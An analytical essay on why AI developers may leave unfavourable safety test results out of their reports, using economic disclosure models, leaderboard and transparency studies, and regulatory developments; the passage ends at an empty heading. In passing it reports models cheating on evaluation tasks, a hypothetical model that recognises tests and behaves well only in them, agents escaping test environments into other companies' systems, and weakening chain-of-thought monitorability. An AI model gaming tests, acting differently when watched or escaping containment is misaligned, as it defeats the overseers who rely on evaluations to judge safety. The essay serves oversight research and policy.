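S = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

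A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing, which earns it an estimate of t, and silence, which earns it S. If S were higher than t, it would prefer to hide, and so would developers with slightly better results, so t would not be the cut-off. If S were lower, it would prefer to publish. Setting S equal to t and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

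Its positive solution is:

t = [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)] / q

For q = 0.5, the cut-off is (0.707 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.41. As q approaches 1, the cut-off falls to 0 and unravelling returns.

| Chance that the developer holds a result (q) | Cut-off for publishing (t) | Share of all developers hiding a result | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
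| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | – |

The cut-off is also the regulator's estimate for the model of a developer that reports nothing. With q = 0.5, a developer that knows its model is the worst possible can stay silent and still receive an estimate of 0.41.

More testing may not reduce hiding at first. When q, the share of developers that have a test result, rises from 0.5 to 0.75, developers become more willing to publish mediocre results, but more of them have bad results to hide, and the share hiding something goes up. Even a small doubt about whether a developer has a result lets many others hide theirs. If only 1 developer in 100 lacks a result, 9 in 100 hide theirs, because outsiders can't tell which developers have none.

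In this model, the regulator's estimate is correct for silent developers as a group, but the regulator can't tell them apart. With q = 0.9, the group mixes untested models, which average 0.5, with models that tested badly, which average 0.12, so the regulator has to assign them all 0.24. This is unfair to a developer that hasn't run the test and generous to one that ran it and failed badly.

Jung and Kwon suggest that investors can discover that a manager withheld information if they learn bad news on their own and the manager then publishes something to show that the situation isn't as bad as they feared. Similarly, if outsiders found a dangerous flaw in a model and the developer responded with a months-old internal test, the regulator would learn that the developer had withheld the result.

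The model treats q as fixed, but developers decide whether to run a test, and that decision can depend on what the reader expects. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) studies a seller who doesn't know what an asset is worth, can pay for a test and can then choose whether to show the result. Buyers can't tell an untested asset from one whose owner is hiding a bad score. In the paper's simplest example, the asset is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Suppose an accurate test costs the seller 0.3 and showing the result is free.

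Buyers' expectations about testing are self-fulfilling here. If buyers expect sellers to test, they assume a product with no reported result is worth 0. A seller that skips the test then gets nothing, while one that tests gets 0.5 on average, or 0.2 after the 0.3 cost of the test, so sellers test. If buyers expect no testing, they pay 0.5 for a product with no reported result. A seller that tests then gets 1 half the time, and the other half it can hide the bad result and get 0.5. That averages 0.75, or 0.45 after the cost of the test, which is less than the 0.5 it would get without testing, so sellers don't test.

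A regulator that publicly states that it expects a virology result may therefore get more virology tests than one that treats a missing result as normal, even without the legal power to order them. A mandate would raise q directly.

### When publishing is costly

A developer may also withhold results because publishing them could do harm. A detailed report on a model's biological abilities might help an attacker, reveal methods to a competitor or give a plaintiff's lawyer something to quote. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia modelled the harm from disclosure as a fixed cost, c, that everyone in the model knows.

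With quality again spread evenly between 0 and 1, a developer at the cut-off t gets t − c if it publishes, where c is the cost of publishing, and t/2, the average quality of everyone below it, if it doesn't. These are equal when t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, developers hide results below 0.2, and with a cost of 0.5 or more, none publishes. Every silent developer in this version has a result, so the regulator at least knows that it is missing something. The regulator could reduce the problem by letting developers report in confidence, since much of the cost comes from competitors and attackers reading the report.

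*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines these explanations. In its model, each firm has its own cost of disclosure, which the firm knows but the reader doesn't. If the cost is always zero, the result is unravelling. If it is the same for every firm, the model reduces to Verrecchia's. If it is zero with probability q and infinite otherwise, the model reduces to Dye's, because an infinite cost prevents disclosure just as having no evidence does.

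When costs vary between these extremes, the reader cannot rely on a single cut-off, because a firm with a low cost may publish bad news while another with a high cost withholds good news. Bertomeu and colleagues find this pattern in 19,060 yearly observations of company earnings forecasts. They measure each forecast against what analysts expected, in standard deviations of actual earnings. The average published forecast was 0.21 above expectations, so managers favoured good news, but they also published plenty of bad news. The estimated cost of disclosure averaged 1.77 on the same scale, with a standard deviation of 4.04. Assuming that costs follow a bell curve, as in the model, about a third of managers would gain from disclosure even before counting any effect on the share price.

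The estimated penalty for silence was small, because managers could easily have had other reasons for staying silent. Investors took silence to mean that earnings were 0.11 below expectations.

If a developer applied the same cut-off to every result, a regulator could infer from a bad score in the system card that any results left out were worse. But if disclosing some results harms the developer more than disclosing others, it may report one problem because doing so harms it little, and omit another of the same size. The regulator therefore cannot infer from the reported score how good or bad the omitted results are.

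The numbers probably don't carry over to AI. The main estimates assume that the cost of disclosure is unrelated to how good or bad the news is, and Bertomeu and colleagues show that the estimates change if this assumption is wrong. It probably is wrong for dangerous capabilities, since the most alarming results are often the riskiest to publish. If so, a regulator should expect the omissions to be worse than a model with that assumption would predict.

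They also show that everyone may disclose even when disclosure is costly, contrary to a common assumption. When results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a developer near the bottom is barely better than the average of those below it, so it won't pay much to stand out. But when extremely bad outcomes are common enough, even a bad developer is much better than the average of those below it. In one of their examples, that gap is at least 1 for every developer, so all of them disclose if the fixed cost is less than 1. If the harms from frontier models have a similar distribution, a regulator has good reason to be especially harsh about silence on catastrophic risks. But the example assumes that every developer has a result and that everyone knows the cost.

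### One pass from many tests

So far each developer has had at most one result, but real developers run many tests and can choose among them. Milgrom considers a salesman with N independent pieces of evidence and a buyer who has time to look at only k of them. The salesman shows the k best. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item he saw.

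This works because the buyer knows N. Milgrom suggests studying the case in which N is random and nobody can verify it, but doesn't do so himself. A regulator reading a system card usually faces that case.

In the numerical example, safe models pass a test with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.3, so a single pass, reported without selection, raises the probability that a model is safe from 0.50 to 0.75. Now suppose the developer privately runs five tests and shows the regulator one pass if the model passes any of them.

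An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, which is 0.168. Its developer therefore has a pass to show with probability 0.83. For a safe model the probability is 0.99999. Bayes' rule gives:

P(safe, given one selected pass) = (0.99999 × 0.5) / (0.99999 × 0.5 + 0.83193 × 0.5) = 0.55

| Tests run in private | Chance of a pass to show, if unsafe | Chance of a pass to show, if safe | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "safe" after the pass |
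|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.51 |

With ten tests the pass is almost worthless, even though the developer has reported it accurately.

Among 1,000 models, half of them unsafe, about 916 would pass at least one of five private tests, and 416 of those would be unsafe. A regulator that mistook each reported pass for the result of the model's only test would think that only a quarter of the passing models were unsafe, when the true share is 45%.

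The calculation assumes that test results are independent among unsafe models, and likewise among safe ones, so an unsafe model that fails one test is no less likely to pass the next. Real tests overlap. If all five had exactly the same blind spot, an unsafe model would pass all of them or none, and the developer would gain nothing by picking the best result. A pass would still raise the belief that the model is safe to 0.75. If the five were equivalent to two independent tests, that belief would be 0.66. Selection therefore distorts the evidence most when the tests differ from one another. But a developer can also get extra attempts at a single test by changing the prompts, the computing budget or the way it counts refusals.

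The inference also depends on the developer showing only one pass, however many it had. If the regulator knew that the developer had run five tests and was free to report them all, it would treat the four unreported results as failures, and unravelling would start again. The selected pass is ambiguous because the regulator doesn't know how many other results there are.

That ambiguity hurts honest developers. Suppose the regulator thinks it equally likely that a developer ran one test or five. A reported pass then raises its estimate of the probability that the model is safe to 0.63. If the developer ran only one test, the estimate should be 0.75, but the developer has no way to prove that it didn't run four more. The same uncertainty helps a developer that ran five tests, because its reported pass justifies an estimate of only 0.55.

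### Do readers treat silence as bad news?

This reasoning assumes that readers draw the right conclusion when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin tested that assumption in a laboratory experiment (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). In a simple game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. They also asked senders what they thought receivers would do, and asked receivers about their own beliefs, which helps to distinguish mistaken beliefs from careless decisions.

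Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the game did not fully unravel to complete disclosure. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Receivers mostly acted in line with their own beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough of senders who disclosed nothing.

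In the example with four safety levels, a trusting regulator encourages developers to hide results. If the regulator assumes that a silent developer has a safety level of 2.2, developers at levels 1 and 2 both prefer to say nothing. The silent group averages 1.5, so the regulator overestimates it by 0.7. It also cannot tell the two levels apart, which a sceptical regulator could do without extra effort.

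An expert regulator may do better than the people in this experiment. It deals repeatedly with the same few companies, and its staff know which tests a serious developer would normally run. They can also discuss a suspicious omission with colleagues before deciding what it means. The regulator can announce that it will treat a missing result as a failure, which gives developers a reason to publish.

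Feedback is the less certain advantage. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough when they lacked repeated feedback, and a regulator may wait a long time to learn what a developer left out. The regulator could create its own feedback by running the missing tests on released models and comparing the results with what the developer published. Otherwise, its staff could read system cards for years without learning whether they trust the cards too much.

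Unlike the receivers in a simple disclosure game, a regulator can also ask the developer direct questions, such as whether it ran a virology test and how many versions it ran. Where the law punishes false statements, a developer that wants to hide a result must then either refuse to answer, or lie and risk punishment. A refusal is much harder to explain away than a gap in a 200-page report. But the regulator has to know which questions to ask, and if the developer truthfully answers that it didn't run a test, the regulator still has no result.

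## How selective are frontier developers' reports in practice?

The best-documented case of developers testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

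In "The Leaderboard Illusion", Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some developers enter several unreleased versions of a model at once, see how each one scored and publish only the best. To count these private versions, they collected about 5,800 of the site's head-to-head contests between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Academic laboratories had none, so the researchers suspected that the site had told only some developers about the option.

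They then entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so luck alone could explain the gap. But a developer that can withdraw scores can benefit from that luck by keeping only the higher score. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

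If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score roughly 22 points above their average through luck alone. The gain could be larger if the versions differed. Singh and colleagues could not work out how much Meta gained because they could not see the scores of its private versions.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. But rivalry doesn't explain their result with identical copies, which is expected from ordinary sampling error.

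Developers have a similar incentive to choose among private results on tests for dangerous capabilities, although on these tests the reassuring scores are low ones. The Arena case shows that large developers run many private tests when the rules allow it.

### What published reports leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about their models, from training data to testing and use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Some of that fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges that the criteria changed in 2025 for the first time, and the index also added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power behind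 its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies reported many tests of capabilities and risks but said little about how they ran them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. Under the unravelling argument, companies in the middle would be disclosing more to set themselves apart from those below.

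Companies seem to disclose more when asked. For the 2024 edition, the index team asked companies to submit reports, and on average each company published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Companies may have left much of the missing information unpublished before then only because nobody had asked for it.

The index covers much more than safety tests. For tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 things a reader needs to know about a chemical or biological benchmark. The checklist includes the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods and the scores of human experts.

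In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

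Some items on the checklist are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so the reviewers counted 23 in all. At least one report fully or partly satisfied each of 16 items, but none satisfied the other seven. No report fully described its elicitation, gave an example question or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. For any single test, the Opus 4 report satisfied at most 11 of 23 applicable items, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

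Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out human expert scores, which made the model's results look much less alarming. The report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests, and it did somewhat better on each. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the humans had taken a harder version of the virology test.

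These three reports are old for this field, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. OpenAI counted refusals in two ways in its card for GPT-6 Astra, which fits that impression.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a newer audit, still found gaps. It looked at whether overseers can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. It identified five things developers should report, including whether the written reasoning reflects what the model did and how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported some of the five, but none reported them all. Each item was reported by at least one of them, so all five can be published.

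According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention outside testers only in general terms and give few details of their methods.

### How far test conditions move a result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. To play, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and helps it keep track of what has happened. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available as it plays.

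The Standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies, but a regulator worried about danger should care more about the higher score, since a malicious user would choose whatever tools work best. OpenAI's launch announcement said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true with only one of the two harnesses. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer would be tempted to quote the lower score instead.

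The scoring rule can matter even more than the tools. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR runs the model on many tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

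Models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

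Each way of scoring has a reasonable use. An employer who wants a job done should count cheating as failure. A regulator might find cheating more worrying than an honest success, because it shows the model can find and exploit weaknesses. A developer could therefore choose the figure it liked best and give a good reason for doing so.

The format of the questions can also hide progress, as Reed and colleagues found with the virology test in OpenAI's o3 report. OpenAI asked the model to pick one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models the harder task of identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling, so OpenAI's report made o3 look no better than o1 at virology. SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report came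 out, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

### What the new laws have brought out

California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so changes to those frameworks affect what developers test and report. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction.

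Developers failed to identify 64% of the changes under the strict standard and 30% under a looser one, which accepts an account that mentions the subject of the change. Three quarters of all changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

These figures depend heavily on judgment. A language model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no second person coded them independently. The practice also varies between companies. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of recent revisions that show every change to the text. Without such a copy, a reader who sees no virology result in a new report may not realise that the developer used to promise one.

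The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy, but no one seems to have systematically studied the first reports under the law. Compliance has been disputed in at least one case. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model high risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

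OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a high cyber rating alone did not trigger those safeguards, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model. No court or regulator has ruled on the allegation. But a developer can't be held firmly to a promise if it can decide what the promise meant on the day it releases the model. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, credits the large developers with fuller frameworks but complains that some still lack numerical thresholds.

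The European AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

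Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, gave more detail in Lisbon in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the requests to the largest companies covered what measures they had in place, how they had used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. The companies had replied, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers.

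The office had meanwhile sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about cases in which their agents had escaped from test environments and reached other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

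Her explanation, which was fairly generous to the companies, was that they sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, some of the missing reports concern events the developer had not yet discovered, and a stricter duty to disclose would not have produced them sooner. But the Commission was already receiving reports and still had to ask for a count of incidents, which suggests the reports were hard to add up.

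### Reasons for leaving things out

Developers do publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI has admitted that its models have become harder to monitor, and Davies and Bearman found that all three companies in their audit had disclosed such problems. Google DeepMind called the monitoring of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models". The Future of Life Institute, which is often critical of the industry, praises Anthropic's transparency and its strong elicitation in tests for misalignment.

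A US senator pressed OpenAI's chief executive for answers after the company disclosed that Astra's monitorability had declined. OpenAI released the model anyway, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. A rival watching this might also conclude that saying nothing would have been easier.

Some omissions protect security or trade secrets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that disclosing information about models used inside a company could reveal research plans to competitors or help an attacker or a misaligned model get around safeguards.

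Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body could see the omitted material and state publicly that it had done so. A developer that refuses even confidential disclosure must have some reason besides the risks of publication, though it could be as ordinary as fear of leaks. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it finds.

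Haste explains some gaps in these reports better than security does. Publishing human experts' average score on a test, for example, would hardly help an attacker, especially when the score is already in print. McCaslin and colleagues point out that many teams produce model reports on tight commercial schedules, which makes mistakes more likely.

Zhu's data give some evidence about motive. Careless record-keeping should leave out good and bad changes about equally often, because the people writing the summary don't know about everything their colleagues altered. A company protecting its image should leave out weakenings more often. Developers left out weakenings more often overall, and in seven of the eight pairs of versions where Zhu could make the comparison. This favours image protection as the explanation, but it doesn't prove intent in any particular case. Writers naturally mention the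 changes they are proud of, and some may do so without meaning to hide the rest.

### The tests nobody reported

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for better reporting of AI tests, uses the term "file-drawer" risk for the possibility that developers leave disappointing results unpublished. None of these studies can measure this risk for dangerous-capability tests. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private model versions only because Meta had tested them on another organization's website. When a developer runs a virology test on its own computers, there may be no evidence outside the company that the test took place.

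The scoring systems can reward a developer for hiding results. Suppose one company runs five biology tests, describes the three reassuring ones in full detail and leaves out the other two. A second company runs the same five and reports them all, but carelessly. STREAM grades how well a report describes the tests it includes, so the first company would score higher. Readers could not tell from either report how many tests the company had run, which largely determines how strong the evidence from a reported pass is.

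Davies and Bearman want evaluators with deeper access, perhaps working inside the companies, to repeat their audit. *Evaluation Cards* suggests asking developers directly whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results. It also suggests that developers write down their plans before testing and publish a hash of the document, a short code computed from its contents. A developer could keep the plans secret until later, but any change to them would produce a different code. Outsiders could then check the finished report against the original plans and spot a missing result, provided the developer had included the test in those plans.

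## What does a fixed battery add, and when does it backfire?

A developer that registers its test plan in advance still decides what goes into the plan. Under a fixed battery, the regulator writes the plan, and every developer has to carry it out and report all the results. Developers then can't explain a missing virology result by saying they never ran the test, or run several tests and report only the best result.

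Once no developer can claim to have skipped the test, everyone knows that a result exists, so the unravelling argument applies again. A regulator would still be wise to demand the results. In theory it could assume the worst about any developer that kept quiet, but many receivers in the experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin were too trusting of silence.

### Five tests with nothing hidden

In the numerical example, a safe model passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 3, and each failure divides them by 7. Suppose the regulator requires five such tests, sees every result and starts from even odds. For 1,000 models, half of them unsafe, it can expect roughly the following:

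| Passes out of five | Safe models | Unsafe models | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 295 | 1 | 243 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 164 | 14 | 11.6 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 36 | 66 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 4 | 154 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 264 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.01 |

A model that passes three of the five tests is probably unsafe, because safe models rarely fail twice. If the developer had run the same tests in private and shown only one pass, the regulator would have put the probability that the model is safe at 0.55.

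Under private testing, 500 safe models and 416 unsafe ones would have at least one passing result to show. If the regulator instead accepts only models that pass at least four of the five required tests, it accepts 459 safe models and 15 unsafe ones. The tests are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from seeing all the results. However, this rule also rejects 41 safe models.

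A regulator can also choose more informative tests than developers would. According to the economics paper *Test Design*, sellers who choose their own tests are likely to settle on simple pass/fail certification, and a social planner could give the market more information by raising the standard. If a stricter test lowered the pass rates in the example from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.1, a single pass would raise the belief in "safe" to 0.89 instead of 0.75.

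### Tests that share a blind spot

The figure of 0.996 depends on the five tests being independent among safe models and among unsafe ones. If the tests were effectively copies of one another, five passes would provide no more evidence than one, and the belief would rise only to 0.75.

Even a small overlap in what the tests miss can greatly weaken the battery. Suppose one unsafe model in ten has a danger that none of the five tests can detect, perhaps because the model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them. These models pass each test as often as safe ones do. The other unsafe models pass each test with probability 0.233, so the pass rate for all unsafe models on each test is still 0.3, and no single test looks any worse than before.

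But about 30 unsafe models in the 1,000 now pass all five tests, instead of 1, and five passes raise the probability that a model is safe to only 0.91. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because a safe model is at most ten times as likely as an unsafe one to pass them all, however many there are. The probability therefore can't exceed 10/11, which is also about 0.91. A regulator in this position would do better to replace one of the five tests with a quite different one than to add five more like them.

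### Why a duty to publish is not a duty to test

Requiring developers to publish their test results while leaving them free to choose their tests can discourage testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached the conclusion, which they called paradoxical, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

The earlier example of a seller who can test in secret helps to show why. The asset was worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and because the test cost 0.3, sellers tested only if buyers expected them to. Suppose the seller is now a developer, the buyers are a regulator, and the test is very cheap. As long as publishing is voluntary, a developer gains by testing and hiding a bad result, even if the regulator expects no tests. The regulator can work this out, so it lowers its estimate for silent developers from 0.5 to 0. A developer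 that doesn't test then gets 0, so all of them test and the regulator learns every result.

Developers get 0.5 on average, the same as if nobody had tested. They would prefer to avoid the expense of testing, but Haghpanah and colleagues explain that a seller that chooses not to test can't prove that it hasn't.

If publishing is compulsory, the regulator knows that a silent developer has no test result and gives it 0.5. A developer that tests gets 1 or 0, which also averages 0.5, but it has to pay for the test, so even a tiny cost is enough to stop all testing.

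*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) also studies how disclosure rules affect the decision to test. In its model, testing costs differ between owners, and outsiders can't see them. Suppose the same developers have testing costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Call the share that test T and the estimate for a silent developer s. Under voluntary publication, a developer gains from a test only when the result is good, so it tests if its cost is below half of 1 − s. That gives T = (1 − s)/2. The silent group consists of developers that didn't test and developers hiding a 0, so s = (1 − T)/(2 − T). Solving the two equations gives T = 0.29 and s = 0.41.

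| Rule | Share that test | Share that publish | Estimate for silent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing is voluntary | 29% | 15% | 0.41 |
| Developers must publish any result | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Developers must test and publish | 100% | 100% | – |

When tests are expensive, voluntary publication therefore doesn't lead to complete unravelling, because developers with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for those that found testing too expensive. The regulator still learns something about 15% of the models, whereas it would learn nothing about any of them under a duty to publish.

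*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) splits the incentive to test into two parts. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests can hide bad news, which in the example raises its average payoff from 0.50 to 0.71 before the cost of the test. People suspect a firm that doesn't test of hiding something, which lowers its payoff from 0.50 to 0.41. A duty to publish removes both effects, but some firms in the paper's model still test because knowing their product's risk helps them set a better price.

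Economists disagree about whether disclosure should be voluntary or mandatory. Shavell concluded in 1994 that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information and that sellers should have to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell found that either rule can be better for society. In their model, voluntary disclosure leads firms to find and publish more good news, so people buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. That benefit matters less to a regulator worried about catastrophic harm, because developers that find a serious danger still keep it to themselves. The best argument for letting them do so is that they at least know about the danger and might fix it.

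How much a duty to publish discourages testing also depends on what happens to untested models. Suppose the regulator allows release whenever it puts the probability that a model is safe at 0.5 or higher. An untested model in the running example is exactly at 0.5, so its developer can release it. A test would have a 40% chance of failure, which would lower the probability to 0.125, and a pass would gain the developer nothing. If the regulator required 0.7, the untested model could not be released, and the developer would welcome a test that gave it a 60% chance of release. The American state laws require only the tests that a developer's own framework promises, so they are closer to the first case.

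Developers watch a model throughout its training, so they may also have suspicions before they test it. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, find that if owners know more than others before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer leads to the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can be more efficient under some conditions. If developers must publish their results, those most worried about a model's virology capabilities have the most reason not to test them. A regulator could treat a missing test as a warning sign, but it would then have to suspect every untested model.

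Even a public register of tests could backfire. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) compares a sender who gathers evidence in secret with one whose efforts the receiver can see. In both cases, the sender may keep the findings private. When the receiver can see the effort, the sender in effect chooses to learn nothing, because it can then show that it has nothing to hide. Seeing the effort never makes the receiver better off. Unlike the receiver in this model, however, a regulator with a required list of tests can punish ignorance. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mandatory disclosure would not discourage testing if the government could perfectly control which tests firms ran.

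### Could a regulator do as well without committing itself?

A regulator that commits to a rule can no longer judge each case on its merits. It would have no reason to commit if it could learn just as much by drawing sensible conclusions from whatever developers sent. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) prove in *Evidence Games* that commitment adds nothing in a broad class of situations.

Their main example is a dean who wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news keep quiet and blend in with those who have none, so the dean pays everyone who is silent the average for that group:

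(50% × 60 + 25% × 30) / 75% = 50

The dean could not do better by announcing a pay policy in advance. To get professors to admit bad news and pay them differently from silent ones, the dean would have to pay more for bad news than for no news. But professors with bad news are worth less, so such a policy would always leave at least one of the two salaries further from its right level than necessary. The best policy pays both groups 50, the same as the dean would have paid without announcing anything.

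Hart and colleagues show that the same holds much more generally, under these conditions:

- The person with the evidence can withhold it but can't forge it, and can always reveal all of it.
- That person wants the highest possible reward, whatever the evidence.
- The decision-maker has one ideal reward for any given belief and is worse off the further the actual reward is from it.
- People reveal the whole truth when they lose nothing by it, and there is a very small chance that it comes out anyway.

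If these conditions held, a regulator would gain nothing by promising lenient treatment to developers that admit bad results. Hart and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that courts should be free to draw adverse conclusions from a defendant's silence.

Some of the conditions are reasonable for frontier models. Developers mostly want permission to release, whatever their results. But a developer that knew its model was very dangerous might want to hold it back for fear of lawsuits, and the paper includes an example in which commitment helps once the professor's preferences depend on his type. Regulators often must either allow or block a release, rather than pick a point on a scale. That probably isn't a serious problem for the argument, because Glazer and Rubinstein had already shown that for accept-or-reject decisions, the best policy can also arise without commitment, although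 worse outcomes may be possible too.

But the theorem assumes that the professor's evidence exists before he meets the dean, whereas a developer decides which evidence to create. The dean can commit only to how he will reward each piece of evidence. Suppose he could also order every professor to submit a paper for review. Suppose too that professors without evidence are worth 60 on average, because half would turn out to be worth 90 and half 30. The dean would then learn what every professor is worth and could pay each of them correctly. A fixed battery is an order of this kind, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

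The theorem also assumes that the dean is never tired, gullible or under pressure from the university's president. A regulator that tends to trust developers who stay silent, or gives way when a developer has a launch date, could gain from a fixed rule even if all the evidence already existed. The theorem gives good reason to expect little from promises about how officials will treat voluntary reports, but it is a weak argument for letting developers choose the tests.

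### What developers can still do in private

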